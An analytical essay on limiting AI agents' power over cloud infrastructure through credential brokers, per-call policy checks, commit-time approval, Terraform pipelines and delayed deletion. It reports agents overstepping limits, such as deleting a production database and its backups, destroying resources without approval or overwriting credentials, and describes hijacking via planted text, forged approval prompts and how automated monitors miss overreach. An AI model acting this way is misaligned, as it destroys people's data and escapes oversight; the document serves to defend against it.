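Each certificate works once. It contains a *nonce*, a value that the broker records in a database before it acts, and the database rejects a second entry with the same value. If the broker crashes and cannot determine whether the change went through, it treats the certificate as used and the agent has to apply again. This delays the agent but keeps the broker from making the same change twice.

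The prototype added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to changes on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, and 136.9 milliseconds to changes on AWS. The paper's conclusion gives 195 milliseconds for AWS. The paper also gives two times for AWS to issue a credential, 46.7 and 105.2 milliseconds, and replacing the shorter with the longer explains the difference almost exactly (136.9 − 46.7 + 105.2 = 195.4). The higher total probably comes from an earlier set of measurements. Either total is trivial for an agent that restarts a service or edits a firewall. Capacity could matter more to a large company, since AWS began rejecting credential requests once the broker reached about 240 changes per second.

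In the security tests, the broker rejected all 1,000 requests in each of nine scenarios, including forged certificates, reused nonces and parameters outside the contract. Each scenario broke a rule that the broker checks, so these rejections show that the code enforces its own rules. The broker also handled 50 simulated crashes without making any change twice. No scenario tested whether an agent could call the cloud platform directly with a key it had found elsewhere, and the design's security proof assumes that agents have no such key. The broker will also carry out a harmful change if the reviewing service has signed a certificate for it.

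### Railway's fixed tools

Railway opened a remote tool server to the public on 17 April 2026, a week before the PocketOS deletion. The server lets coding agents manage Railway projects over MCP and launched with seven tools. After the deletion, Abdelwahab recommended it as safer than the API, writing that because the tools are predefined, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

This is partly true. None of the seven tools could delete a volume, so an agent with no other access to Railway could not have sent the request that destroyed PocketOS's data. The original setup also had the user approve the connection in a browser and choose which projects it covered, and it left no token on disk.

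But one of the seven tools, `railway-agent`, passes any plain-English request to Railway's own AI agent. Railway's *Changelog #0286* (2026) calls it a "natural-language escape hatch". Railway says this agent can use the same basic operations as the user, across the entire project. A fixed list of tools limits an agent only if the tools are limited, and this one is very open-ended. In *Better Rails for Agents*, De Arkland explains that Railway wanted few tools because long lists use up the model's context and make it worse at choosing between them, and that Railway planned to move more complex work into `railway-agent`. These are good reasons for efficiency, but they have little to do with security.

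Abdelwahab says Railway's agent prepares destructive changes for the user to review before they take effect. But the tool server also has a tool, `accept-deploy`, that applies prepared changes. Railway marks it as destructive and says programs that respect this mark will ask the user first. The safeguard therefore depends on whether the connected coding program respects the mark. De Arkland's published code for `redeploy`, another tool with the same mark, contains no confirmation step of its own.

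*Incident Report*, by a Railway customer called murphycrews, reports that the review step failed. By this account, Railway's agent was investigating why a service could not start and wrongly concluded that the service had no storage. It then created new storage, overwrote the existing credentials and deployed the result without asking. Nobody has verified the account, and the page shows no reply from Railway. If it is accurate, hiding secrets contributed to the mistake, because the agent could see that the credentials were set but assumed they were missing when it could not read them. A broker should tell the agent explicitly that a value exists and is hidden.

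Railway's documented list has also grown to 33 tools, including one that hands work to a *cloud agent*, a coding agent on a virtual machine. Railway says these agents run signed in as the user, with its command-line program already authenticated. An agent that starts with a fixed list of tools can therefore delegate work to another agent that has Railway's full set of commands.

The default connection also now goes through the command-line program and reuses the developer's login on the same machine. If the coding agent can run commands there, it can probably run that program directly and skip the tool server. A local version of the server has a tool for removing volumes. The tool shows a preview and then requires `confirm: true`, but the model fills in the tool's inputs and can supply that value itself.

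Abdelwahab's claim is therefore wrong as a description of the product. Railway's documentation advises customers to review destructive actions and to keep the tool server away from production where possible, which would be unnecessary if an agent could not go rogue. A customer can get closer to the claim by connecting through the browser, keeping other Railway credentials off the machine, and blocking the tools that pass work to other agents. Even then, the agent can redeploy a service with the remaining tools. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau asked for a read-only token. According to the accepted answer, there is no simple read-only alternative. The answer suggested using the tool server and giving the agent written instructions to ask before making changes.

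### All the keys in one place

Like HashiCorp's Vault, a broker keeps standing access of its own, either as the keys or as the right to create them. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) makes the case for centralising. A company registers one gateway with its login system instead of registering every tool server, keeps one audit trail, and can cut off a departing employee in one place. But the gateway also stores and renews the tokens for all those servers, so an attacker who breaks into it may get all of them.

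A broker can lower the average number of keys a company loses while raising the chance that it loses all of them at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten agents each hold one key and each has a 5% chance of losing it in a given year. The company loses an average of 0.5 keys a year. If one broker holds all ten keys and has a 0.5% chance each year of a break-in that exposes them all, the average falls to 0.05. But the chance of losing all ten in the same year rises to 1 in 200, from practically zero if the agents fail independently. A company that could survive losing any one key but not all of them may reasonably prefer to split them among several brokers.

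GitGuardian, a security company, found a configuration bug at Smithery, which hosts tool servers. The bug exposed sensitive files, including an administrative credential with far too many permissions. That credential gave access to more than 3,000 hosted servers and potentially to the keys of thousands of customers. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the bug, and Smithery fixed it on 15 June 2025, two days after learning of it, according to Cyber Security News.

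Smithery's administrative credential was more dangerous than the bug that exposed it, which suggests separating brokers by environment and giving each one only the permissions its agents need. A broker can also create short-lived credentials for each call instead of storing permanent ones. Project Navi (2026) proposes dividing the work between an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner. Jin and colleagues suggest moving the broker's secrets into protected hardware, which would help if an attacker took over the operating system, though their prototype does not use such hardware. The broker should also contain no language model, so that planted text cannot hijack it. Railway's `railway-agent` tool does contain one.

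### Permitted requests from a hijacked agent

A broker doesn't solve the confused deputy problem, because a hijacked agent can still request anything the broker permits. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the same gap in OAuth.

In the online shop example, a simple proxy would still have shared the backup with the attacker, and so would a tool server whose `share-backup` tool accepted any destination account. A broker that validates parameters could restrict the destination to the shop's own second account, even if the cloud platform's permission system could not. In general, the broker's owner should remove every choice that the agent doesn't need to make, and limit how often the agent can repeat an operation. The agent will still have some choices, such as when to restart a service, and an attacker can exploit those.

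Anthropic argues for hiding the credential even when its scope is narrow, because a narrow scope relies on an assumption about what the model can't do with a limited token, and that assumption gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic therefore keeps tokens out of reach of the sandbox where Claude's code runs, and sends tool calls through a proxy outside the sandbox. This is a good argument for using a broker as well as narrow permissions, but not for relaxing the permissions, because a more capable model may also find more harmful uses for the operations it can request.

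### Going round the broker

A broker, like an issuer of short-lived tokens, cannot control a key that the agent finds elsewhere, such as the one in Crane's file. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that many tool servers store long-term keys unencrypted on the local disk, often in files that any user of the machine can read. The agent may then be able to read the key that the server was meant to keep from it.

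One remedy is to run the agent in a sandbox that contains no credentials, and to search the sandbox for any, as Kenney and colleagues did. The search has to be repeated whenever the sandbox changes, and it can miss a key in an unfamiliar format.

A more reliable remedy is for the platform to reject changes from anyone but the broker. On AWS, *Sovereign Execution Broker* recommends an organisation-wide rule that denies high-risk changes unless the caller is the broker or a session that the broker created. On Kubernetes, a checkpoint rejects protected changes that don't carry a valid certificate's identifiers. An agent that finds a stray key then can't use it to make these changes, unless the key belongs to one of the separate emergency accounts for staff. However, every engineer and deployment script must also go through the broker or have an explicit exception, and each exception leaves another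 working key that an agent might find. Every change also depends on the broker, so a broker outage can block urgent repairs.

### One policy for every agent

Unlike a mistake in one agent's own permissions, a mistake in a shared broker's policy affects every agent that uses the broker. Corvic's misconfigured FRED connector failed safely, because the call didn't work and somebody would soon notice. A rule that allows too much is harder to detect, because it doesn't make any calls fail. If an administrator means to permit restarts only in staging but leaves the environment out of the rule, every agent that uses the broker can also restart production, and nobody may notice until an agent does so.

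Tests can catch many such errors if they include requests that the broker should refuse. Kenney and colleagues list such tests as future work for their product. An administrator can also try a new rule on one agent before applying it to the rest, and set the broker to refuse any request that no rule covers. *Sovereign Execution Broker* records the policy version in each certificate and refuses certificates issued under an older version, so correcting a bad rule also cancels any unused approvals that relied on it.

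## Checking and approving each action

A broker can refuse any request that breaks its policy, but somebody has to write that policy, and ordinary permissions are too coarse to serve as one. Permission to delete rows from a bookings table allows an agent to remove one duplicate or every booking the company has. Both requests use the same tool, credential and permission, and differ only in their arguments.

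Surapani and colleagues argue for a new authorization decision at every call. A valid credential identifies the calling agent, but it doesn't show that a person delegated this operation, on this target, with these arguments, at this moment. The right decision can also change within the hour. For example, deleting old records is routine on most days but reckless while the backup system is broken.

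### One database command

Suppose an agent looks after a booking service whose production database is almost full. It proposes to delete login sessions that nobody has used for months:

`DELETE FROM sessions WHERE last_used < '2026-07-01'`

Before the command reaches the database, the policy decision point works through four questions.

1. *Who asked?* The platform identifies the agent, and the monitoring system confirms that it has an open alert for this database.
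2. *Which environment?* The checker looks up the database's address in the company's inventory and finds that it is production. It ignores any label the model supplies. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, and a lookup like this would have corrected the guess.
3. *Which operation?* The checker parses the command, finds a single deletion from one table, and counts 40,000 matching rows.
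4. *Can anyone undo it?* The latest backup finished twenty minutes ago. Engineers have tested restoring it, and the agent cannot delete it.

The checker then reads down a list of rules and stops at the first one that applies:

```
REFUSE  if no open task or alert covers this database
REFUSE  if the command touches backups, accounts or permissions
ASK     if the checker cannot work out what the command will do
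ALLOW   if the command only reads, and the table holds no personal data
ALLOW   if the database is a test copy
ALLOW   if the table is on the clean-up list,
        a tested backup is less than one hour old,
        and the command changes at most 50,000 rows
ASK     in every other case
```

The deletion meets the last ALLOW rule, so it runs at three in the morning without anyone's approval. If the agent proposes `DROP TABLE bookings`, which removes the whole table, the request goes to a person because bookings are not on the clean-up list. The final line matters most because it sends a person any request the rule writer did not foresee.

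Ordinary database permissions could enforce part of this, for example by giving the agent's account no rights over bookings. They are worth setting as well, since they still work if the checker fails, but they can't depend on the age of a backup or the number of rows.

### Why the check sits outside the model

The model that requests an action should not also decide whether to approve it. A hijacked model would approve the attacker's command, and a mistaken one is likely to repeat its mistake when it reviews its own work. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the model may propose an action, but the surrounding software allows it only after a series of checks, and text alone never authorizes it.

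Fixed rules work well for database commands and cloud operations, which have a known structure, but less well for coding agents, which can run almost any command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using a separate language model to check a coding agent's actions. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could sway it, or the tool outputs, which could contain text planted by an attacker. The checker did worse when Anthropic tried including both.

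Anthropic designed this checker to block, among other things, the kind of search for a spare token that led to the PocketOS deletion. The checker blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

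A language model is therefore a useful extra check on commands that nobody foresaw. Any miss rate in that range is far too high for a deletion that would ruin the company, so a fixed rule is better in that case.

### What a check on one call misses

The rule for the booking database applies to each command separately. An agent could delete 40,000 rows, then another 40,000, and stay under the limit each time. Counting rows across the whole task would fix this gap, but different kinds of calls can also combine to cause harm. Suppose another company's rules let an agent copy customer records into an internal folder and publish folders on the company's website. The agent could then make the records public using two calls that the rules allow.

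Surapani and colleagues list limiting accumulated effects among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a ledger that tracks where data came from and shows the reviewer what the next action would complete. Its monitor let far fewer unsafe effects through. But the ledger depends on reliable tracking, and data is hard to trace once an agent has summarised it or moved it to another system.

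A check also depends on correct records. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) report that their system let through none of 9,584 unsafe cases when the records were correct. When they mislabelled tools that make changes as read-only, it let through 9,302, or 97%. A busy administrator could easily have mislabelled the Prisma command that emptied the Supabase database in the same way.

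Other relevant facts are never recorded. For example, a table may look abandoned because only the annual accounts use it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, several participants described agents that did more than anyone had asked but stayed inside their permitted workspace, so every step would have passed a check on permissions alone.

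### When an approval goes out of date

An approval can lapse before the approved change happens. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that obtains approval for a deployment and prepares the release. The owner then withdraws the approval. The release file and its destination haven't changed, so a service that checks only those will deploy the release and report success.

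Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security flaws, all since fixed, in which three agent products went beyond an approval. In five, the approval stayed valid after a change that should have cancelled it, such as somebody rewriting an approved script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something other than what the person had approved, for example by running a command with arguments that the approval prompt left out. Thirteen of the 17 flaws concern one product, OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the fault is in other products.

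The proposed remedy, *commit-time authorization*, requires the service that makes a change to verify the authority for it at the moment the change becomes permanent. The service proceeds only if

approval live ∧ facts current ∧ earlier steps finished ∧ request matches ∧ route still open

The facts are the assumptions behind the approval, such as the version of a record. The route is the work that led to the request, and someone may have cancelled that work in the meantime.

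The same approval must meet all five conditions. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket, and the ticket then moves to version 8. A second manager approves the change for version 8 but later withdraws that approval. A careless check tests separately for a live approval and for one that matches the current version. The first approval satisfies one test and the second satisfies the other, so the change goes through even though nobody currently approves of changing version 8.

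The final check and the change must also form one indivisible operation, such as a single database transaction. Santos-Grueiro ran 300 requests through a system in which one service held the approvals and another held the tickets. Two of the designs rechecked both services shortly before writing. They caught approvals withdrawn before the recheck but missed those withdrawn between the recheck and the write. In the design that worked, the approval service issues a single-use reservation for the exact change, and the ticket service uses it up in the same operation as the write. A small gap remains, because a reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the approver withdraws the approval first.

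### Whether agents notice a withdrawn approval

A separate experiment tested whether agents would stop by themselves. Five models worked through 18 tasks under instructions to make changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which the agent finished the task without authority:

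| Model | No signal | Agent receives a notice | Agent can query the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests. The "no signal" column makes the agents look worse than they were, since in many of those runs they had no way to discover the change. The last column is more worrying, because a status tool helps only if the agent calls it. GPT-5.6 Sol queried the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12. Notices worked very well for the three strongest models, but an owner can always withdraw approval after the agent has read its last message.

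The service could enforce a withdrawn approval even if the agent did not notice the withdrawal. In 12 runs with GPT, Fable and Sonnet, an agent fixed a bug and tried to publish the fix after the owner had withdrawn approval for production without telling the agent. A release service that ignored the approval published all 12 fixes. A service that checked the approval as it published refused all 12, and in 11 of those runs the agent then used a separately approved staging release, as its instructions allowed. The check also let through all 12 releases that still had approval. In LangChain, a widely used kit for building agents, the standard approval step let through 28 writes that were no longer authorized, and an added check refused all 28.

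The scores are perfect partly because the protected services and the scoring applied the same rule, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges. They do show that the rule can run in real software. Compared with a simpler authoriser, the added component added less than a millisecond on average to a path of roughly 50 milliseconds. On busy systems, the rule also forces retries. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, each with an approval for its current version, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start again.

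The larger obstacle is getting services to adopt this check. A company can build it into its own release service or database, but generally can't add it to AWS. A broker in front of AWS can recheck the approval just before calling AWS, which shortens the delay between check and action but doesn't eliminate it.

An approval can also cover too little. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) examined 542 commits, or saved sets of code changes. In 296 of them, the approved file stayed the same while files it relied on changed. What a deployment script does can therefore often change after a person approves it, even if the script itself stays the same.

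### One approval, two executions

Suppose a user confirms one transfer of $500. The agent receives a single-use token and sends the money, but the reply gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the transfer worked, so it requests a new single-use token for the same confirmation and sends the money again. The user pays twice, although the agent used each token only once. Xu and colleagues call this *semantic replay*.

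The danger of repeating an infrastructure change depends on the operation. Deleting the same server twice does no extra harm, but adding two servers twice leaves the company paying for four. The single-use certificates in *Sovereign Execution Broker* would not prevent this duplication if the reviewing service signed a second certificate without checking whether the first change had gone through.

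Xu and colleagues tested how often agents repeat a high-risk action when its result is unclear. Across 10,152 runs, covering 282 actions and three model families, the agents proposed the same action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% when a confirmation went missing, 46% after a timeout, and 24% after a handover or restart. Real systems return unclear results far less often than these tests did, so agents in ordinary use will repeat actions much less. But unclear results are more common during an outage, when networks are unreliable and replies go missing, and that is also when an operations agent is busiest.

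The remedy is to keep a lasting record of each approval and count uses against that record, no matter how many tokens the issuer creates. The record moves from *issued* to *prepared* to *committed*, and each use has a fixed reference number that the agent's software sends with the request. If the software retries the request, it sends the same number, and the receiving service returns the earlier result without repeating the change.

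Xu and colleagues tested this 12,000 times by killing and restarting processes at awkward moments, and found no duplicates as long as the receiving service recognised repeated numbers. When it didn't, duplicates returned. An ordinary ledger on a server worked just as well as the special token they had designed, so a team can get this protection from a database it already runs.

### Showing the reviewer the real command

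These checks make sure that the software respects an approval, but the person may still misunderstand what they are approving. Many coding agents write the description that the person reads. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) discusses an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which a hijacked agent forges that description. In Weng's example, the prompt reads "Apply the recommended editor settings" while the command downloads and runs an attacker's program.

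Weng proposes a separate program that intercepts the actual command, decodes any obfuscated parts, and writes the description itself. It also takes a fingerprint of the approved command and refuses to run anything that doesn't match. Sending the request to the reviewer's phone is not enough by itself. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out that in one such system already used for agents, the details shown on the phone come from the software requesting approval.

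Describing commands accurately is hard. Weng tested a prototype on 1,330 documented ways of abusing ordinary Unix tools. It raised a warning for 90.0% of them and let the rest through silently. On 28,798 examples of everyday use, it would have interrupted the user for 95.9%, mostly because it could not tell what the command did. Adding tools to the prototype's trusted list reduces the interruptions but lets more abuse through. Weng also assumes that the agent can't bypass the prototype or draw over the approval window, but has not yet built those protections.

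An operations agent can avoid much of this difficulty by making requests with a fixed structure. Software can accurately describe a request to restart one named service in a single sentence, for example. Shell commands are much harder to describe accurately. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of problems with agents, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

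### How well people review

Users of Claude Code approve 93% of requests according to Anthropic's description of the automated checker, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not by itself show that users review carelessly, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were safe. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands.

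A test of a reviewer's accuracy must include a command the reviewer should refuse. Anthropic had an outside company run a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 prompts. The automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

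Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated checker the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and an engineer responsible for a live database would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

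Research on code review supports the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, and reports that approval rose while scrutiny fell. Approval may have risen partly because the agents' code improved.

People who tire of prompts also turn them off. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, and in 80 of these the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Clicking "don't ask again" turns approval for one action into standing permission, often without anyone treating it as a decision about access.

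### Asking less often

Approval can still prevent disasters. At PocketOS, a mandatory approval would have held up the deletion until Crane answered, and he would very probably have refused if the prompt had stated that the agent was about to delete a production volume and its backups. Reviewers also know things that no policy contains, such as that a big customer is about to start a sale.

The objection is that such a prompt might be the 150th the reviewer sees that day. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each. The reviews take 100 minutes, nearly all of it spent on harmless requests. If the person reviews only the 10 irreversible calls, the total falls to five minutes. The person could even spend five minutes on each of those calls and still take only half the original time.

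Reducing the number of prompts helps only if users are still asked about the actions that need their approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used an automated reviewer on 18 simulated actions. The reviewer allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. This is encouraging, but 18 actions are far too few to establish how often such a reviewer would let a dangerous one through.

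In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, agents can edit files in the user's project without asking, but must ask before submitting a job or writing elsewhere in the user's home directory. The restriction on writing elsewhere protects the approval system, because an agent that could edit its own configuration without approval might turn off the prompts. Claude Code similarly prevents settings stored in a code repository from putting a session into one of its riskier modes, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

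In most products, the approval prompt shows a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends putting the system's own warning before the agent's explanation, so that a reassuring explanation can't hide a dangerous command. For the booking database, a good prompt would state the environment, the table, the number of rows and the age of the last backup, all of which the checker would look up itself.

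Another approach is to ask people to approve a whole plan, which they seem to read more carefully. The software must then check each later call against the plan, or the agent can get approval for one thing and do another.

These designs address the objection about habit better than telling people to concentrate does, because they remove the repetition that causes it. They are also a reason for caution about Microsoft's advice to automate whatever a team consistently approves. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Before automating an action, a team should check how it turned out the previous times it was approved.

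A shorter queue of requests still doesn't help if nobody is there to answer them. Four of the five agent programs tested in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* wait indefinitely for an answer. An agent waiting for approval at three in the morning leaves the service down, and a reply at nine may approve a repair that no longer fits the fault. Requests should therefore expire, and the team has to decide in advance which repairs the agent may make alone and which are worth waking someone for.

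## Proposed changes, delivery pipelines and reversible operations

An agent that waits for approval usually still has permission to make the change itself. An agent can instead manage infrastructure without write permission to it, by editing a file that describes the intended setup. Another system then applies the change with its own credential.

Engineers call such files *infrastructure as code*. Terraform, a widely used tool from HashiCorp, compares a *configuration*, which lists what should exist, with a *state*, which lists what Terraform already manages. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform creates anything that is only in the configuration and destroys anything that is only in the state. If a setting has changed, Terraform updates the resource in place where the platform allows this, and otherwise destroys and recreates it.

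### A two-line edit that deletes a database

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to double the disk space of a booking database and encrypt it.

1. The agent edits two lines of the configuration and opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of edits that somebody can accept, or *merge*, into the repository.
2. A *delivery pipeline*, a series of automated jobs attached to the repository, runs Terraform to compute the difference between the edited configuration and the running system. Terraform calls this difference a *plan*.
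3. A reviewer or a fixed rule accepts or rejects the plan.
4. After the merge, the pipeline applies the plan with its own credential.

In this example, the platform can enlarge a disk in place but can only encrypt a database when creating it. The agent's edit shows two new values and looks harmless. The plan shows what they would do:

```
# aws_db_instance.bookings must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "bookings" {
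      ~ allocated_storage = 100 -> 200
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true  # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Terraform would delete the database and create an empty one. A reviewer who reads the plan can reject the change and ask for a migration that copies the data first, but one who reads only the edit would probably approve it.

Terraform can also catch this mistake by itself. If the database's entry contains the setting `prevent_destroy = true`, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy the database. But the agent can edit the configuration that contains this setting. If it removes the database's whole entry, it also removes the setting, and Terraform destroys the database. The error message shown in HashiCorp's *Manage resource lifecycle* lists disabling the setting as one way to continue, and an agent trying to get past an error may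 do so. A pipeline rule that rejects any plan to destroy a database is safer, as long as the agent can't edit the rule.

A plan is also only as accurate as the state behind it. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) explains how his agent deleted his course platform's database. He had moved to a new computer without the state file, so Terraform planned to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent, but some duplicates already existed. During the clean-up, the agent unpacked an archive from the old computer, replacing the state with one that described production. It then ran `terraform destroy` with automatic approval, so Terraform didn't wait for anyone to review the planned deletions. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

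### The pipeline's authority

Like a broker, the pipeline has its own authority and often keeps it between changes. It runs fixed steps, but an agent that controls those steps has the same authority indirectly.

GitHub's product for running agents on repositories gives the agent's job minimal, read-only permissions, and separate jobs write any changes after the agent has finished. *Under the hood* (GitHub, 2026) explains that GitHub's ordinary automation puts every step in one shared zone of trust, which suits predictable scripts but would let an untrusted agent do widespread damage. A customer can still remove much of the protection by setting the later jobs to merge pull requests automatically, an option described in GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. If a merge also triggers deployment, the agent can change production without anyone else's approval.

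An agent may also be able to edit the pipeline, because the pipeline's instructions are usually files in the same repository. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) point out that when a pull request alters the tests meant to check it, passing them is no longer independent evidence. They recommend turning off automatic merging for changes to pipeline and infrastructure files, and requiring approval from a person who did not write the change.

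Configuration files can contain code too. *External providers code execution*, a page in the documentation for Digger, a tool that runs Terraform in pipelines, warns that a malicious edit can make Terraform run code that exposes the pipeline's cloud secrets. Terraform can run some of this code while computing the plan, before anyone has approved the change. The page advises using short-lived credentials and letting only trusted people edit the configuration. A team that lets an agent edit the configuration gives up the second safeguard, so it should at least compute plans with a credential that cannot change anything.

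### Reviews that don't happen, and changes too long to read

Soualhi and Suleiman studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in public repositories. They looked at agents' pull requests that changed both an application and its deployment infrastructure. In one dataset, 43.1% of these merged without a review or comment from anyone but the author, and in another, 56.2% did. These unreviewed changes typically merged within about half an hour. When someone else reviewed the change, the median time to merge was 49.8 hours in the first dataset and 15.6 hours in the second.

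The 56.2% figure, compared with 19.0% for similar changes by people, comes from only 80 pull requests. The study also doesn't count authors' reviews of their own pull requests, so some developers may have read their agent's work before merging it. Even so, the figures show that a repository can use pull requests without an independent reviewer checking the changes.

Reviewers can also miss a harmful line in a long change. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) analysed 349,156 infrastructure pull requests. The median change was 71 lines across four files for people, and 302 lines across eight files for agents working under a developer's account. The agents broadened permissions in 24.1% of their additions to existing infrastructure, though the study did not establish that they do so more often than people. About a quarter of the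 agents' migrations and removals might have destroyed stored data, but this figure is tentative because the sample used to check the labels contained only three such cases.

A reviewer shouldn't have to find the one dangerous line among 302. The pipeline can list every deletion and every new permission at the top of the request, and a team can ask its agent to split long changes into shorter ones.

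### What it takes to undo a change

Some harmful changes will still get through, and the damage depends on whether anyone can reverse them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes. The examples here are illustrative.

| Class | What recovery involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing to recover | Reading a server's memory use |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state that no outsider has acted on | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
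| Compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost | Deleting a server that the agent created by mistake |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Restoring a colleague's access after removing it |
| Irreversible | Nothing works | Publishing customer records |

For a change to count as restorable, Waghmare and Sufi require an undo command, a saved copy of the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a tested procedure, and protection for any work done since. In one experiment, someone else edited a file after the agent did, and restoring the saved copy erased that person's work in all eight cases. Removing only the agent's edit worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they were on the same line, the software left the decision to a person.

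The same problem affects databases. If a company restores a 2 a.m. backup at 11 p.m., it loses 21 hours of bookings. Recovery can also leave out parts of what was deleted. Qlik's *App deletion lifecycle events and soft-delete recovery* describes a 14-day window for recovering deleted analytics apps, but a restored app comes back without its notes and alerts.

### Railway's delayed deletion

Railway had several of these protections before an agent deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026. It had made staged changes available to every user (Railway, 2024) and added a delay before deleted projects disappeared (Railway, *Changelog #0230*, 2025). It later extended the delay to volumes.

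*How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, which Abdelwahab wrote before the incident, describes how Railway handles a deletion made in the dashboard. Railway checks that the user is an administrator and, if the account has two-factor login, asks for the second factor. It then schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. If someone cancels the deletion, Railway restores the volume. Otherwise, it destroys the data. But the published code deleted a volume immediately if the request did not ask for a delay.

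Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions through the API. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting backups. With these changes, Crane could have cancelled the deletion himself instead of waiting for Railway to recover the data.

The delay seems to be firm. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a forum thread from August, Railway's automated reply said that nobody, including its own staff, could shorten the 48 hours, so a hijacked agent can't either. But a delayed deletion can look like a failed one. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the user meirelon saw the volume still listed and kept repeating the command. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful method, so the API should return a clear message that the deletion is scheduled.

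The delay also applies only to deleting a volume, not to every way of destroying the data inside it. The May release added standard SSH connections, which let engineers run commands inside a service. Railway's description doesn't indicate that the 48-hour delay would apply to a command that deletes a database's files over SSH.

Staged changes have a similar gap. According to Railway's *Staged Changes*, the user sees the old and new values, can discard individual changes, and then applies the rest. But a copy of instructions for coding agents on agskills.dev includes an API call that applies a change without staging it first. That copy is weak evidence of how Railway works now, but in any case staging protects production only if the identity that proposes a change cannot also apply it.

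### Backups and production in separate accounts

A 48-hour delay is little help if nobody notices the deletion in time, so a company also needs backups that its agent cannot delete. Grigorev assumed he had such backups, but the agent's command deleted AWS's nightly snapshots along with his database. AWS later restored a copy that he couldn't see.

He now keeps extra backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. He also turned on deletion protection, but notes that anyone with the right access can turn it off from the command line. Keeping the backups in a separate account is safer, because the agent's credentials then have no rights over them. The backup system should also be able to add new copies but not delete old ones.

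Production should also have its own account. Claude advised Grigorev to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. With separate accounts, an agent holding a credential for one cannot delete the other, even if it is wrong about which one it is working on. Railway offers weaker separation within a project. An administrator can restrict an environment so that other members can deploy to it by submitting code but cannot see its settings, variables or logs.

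### What nobody can undo

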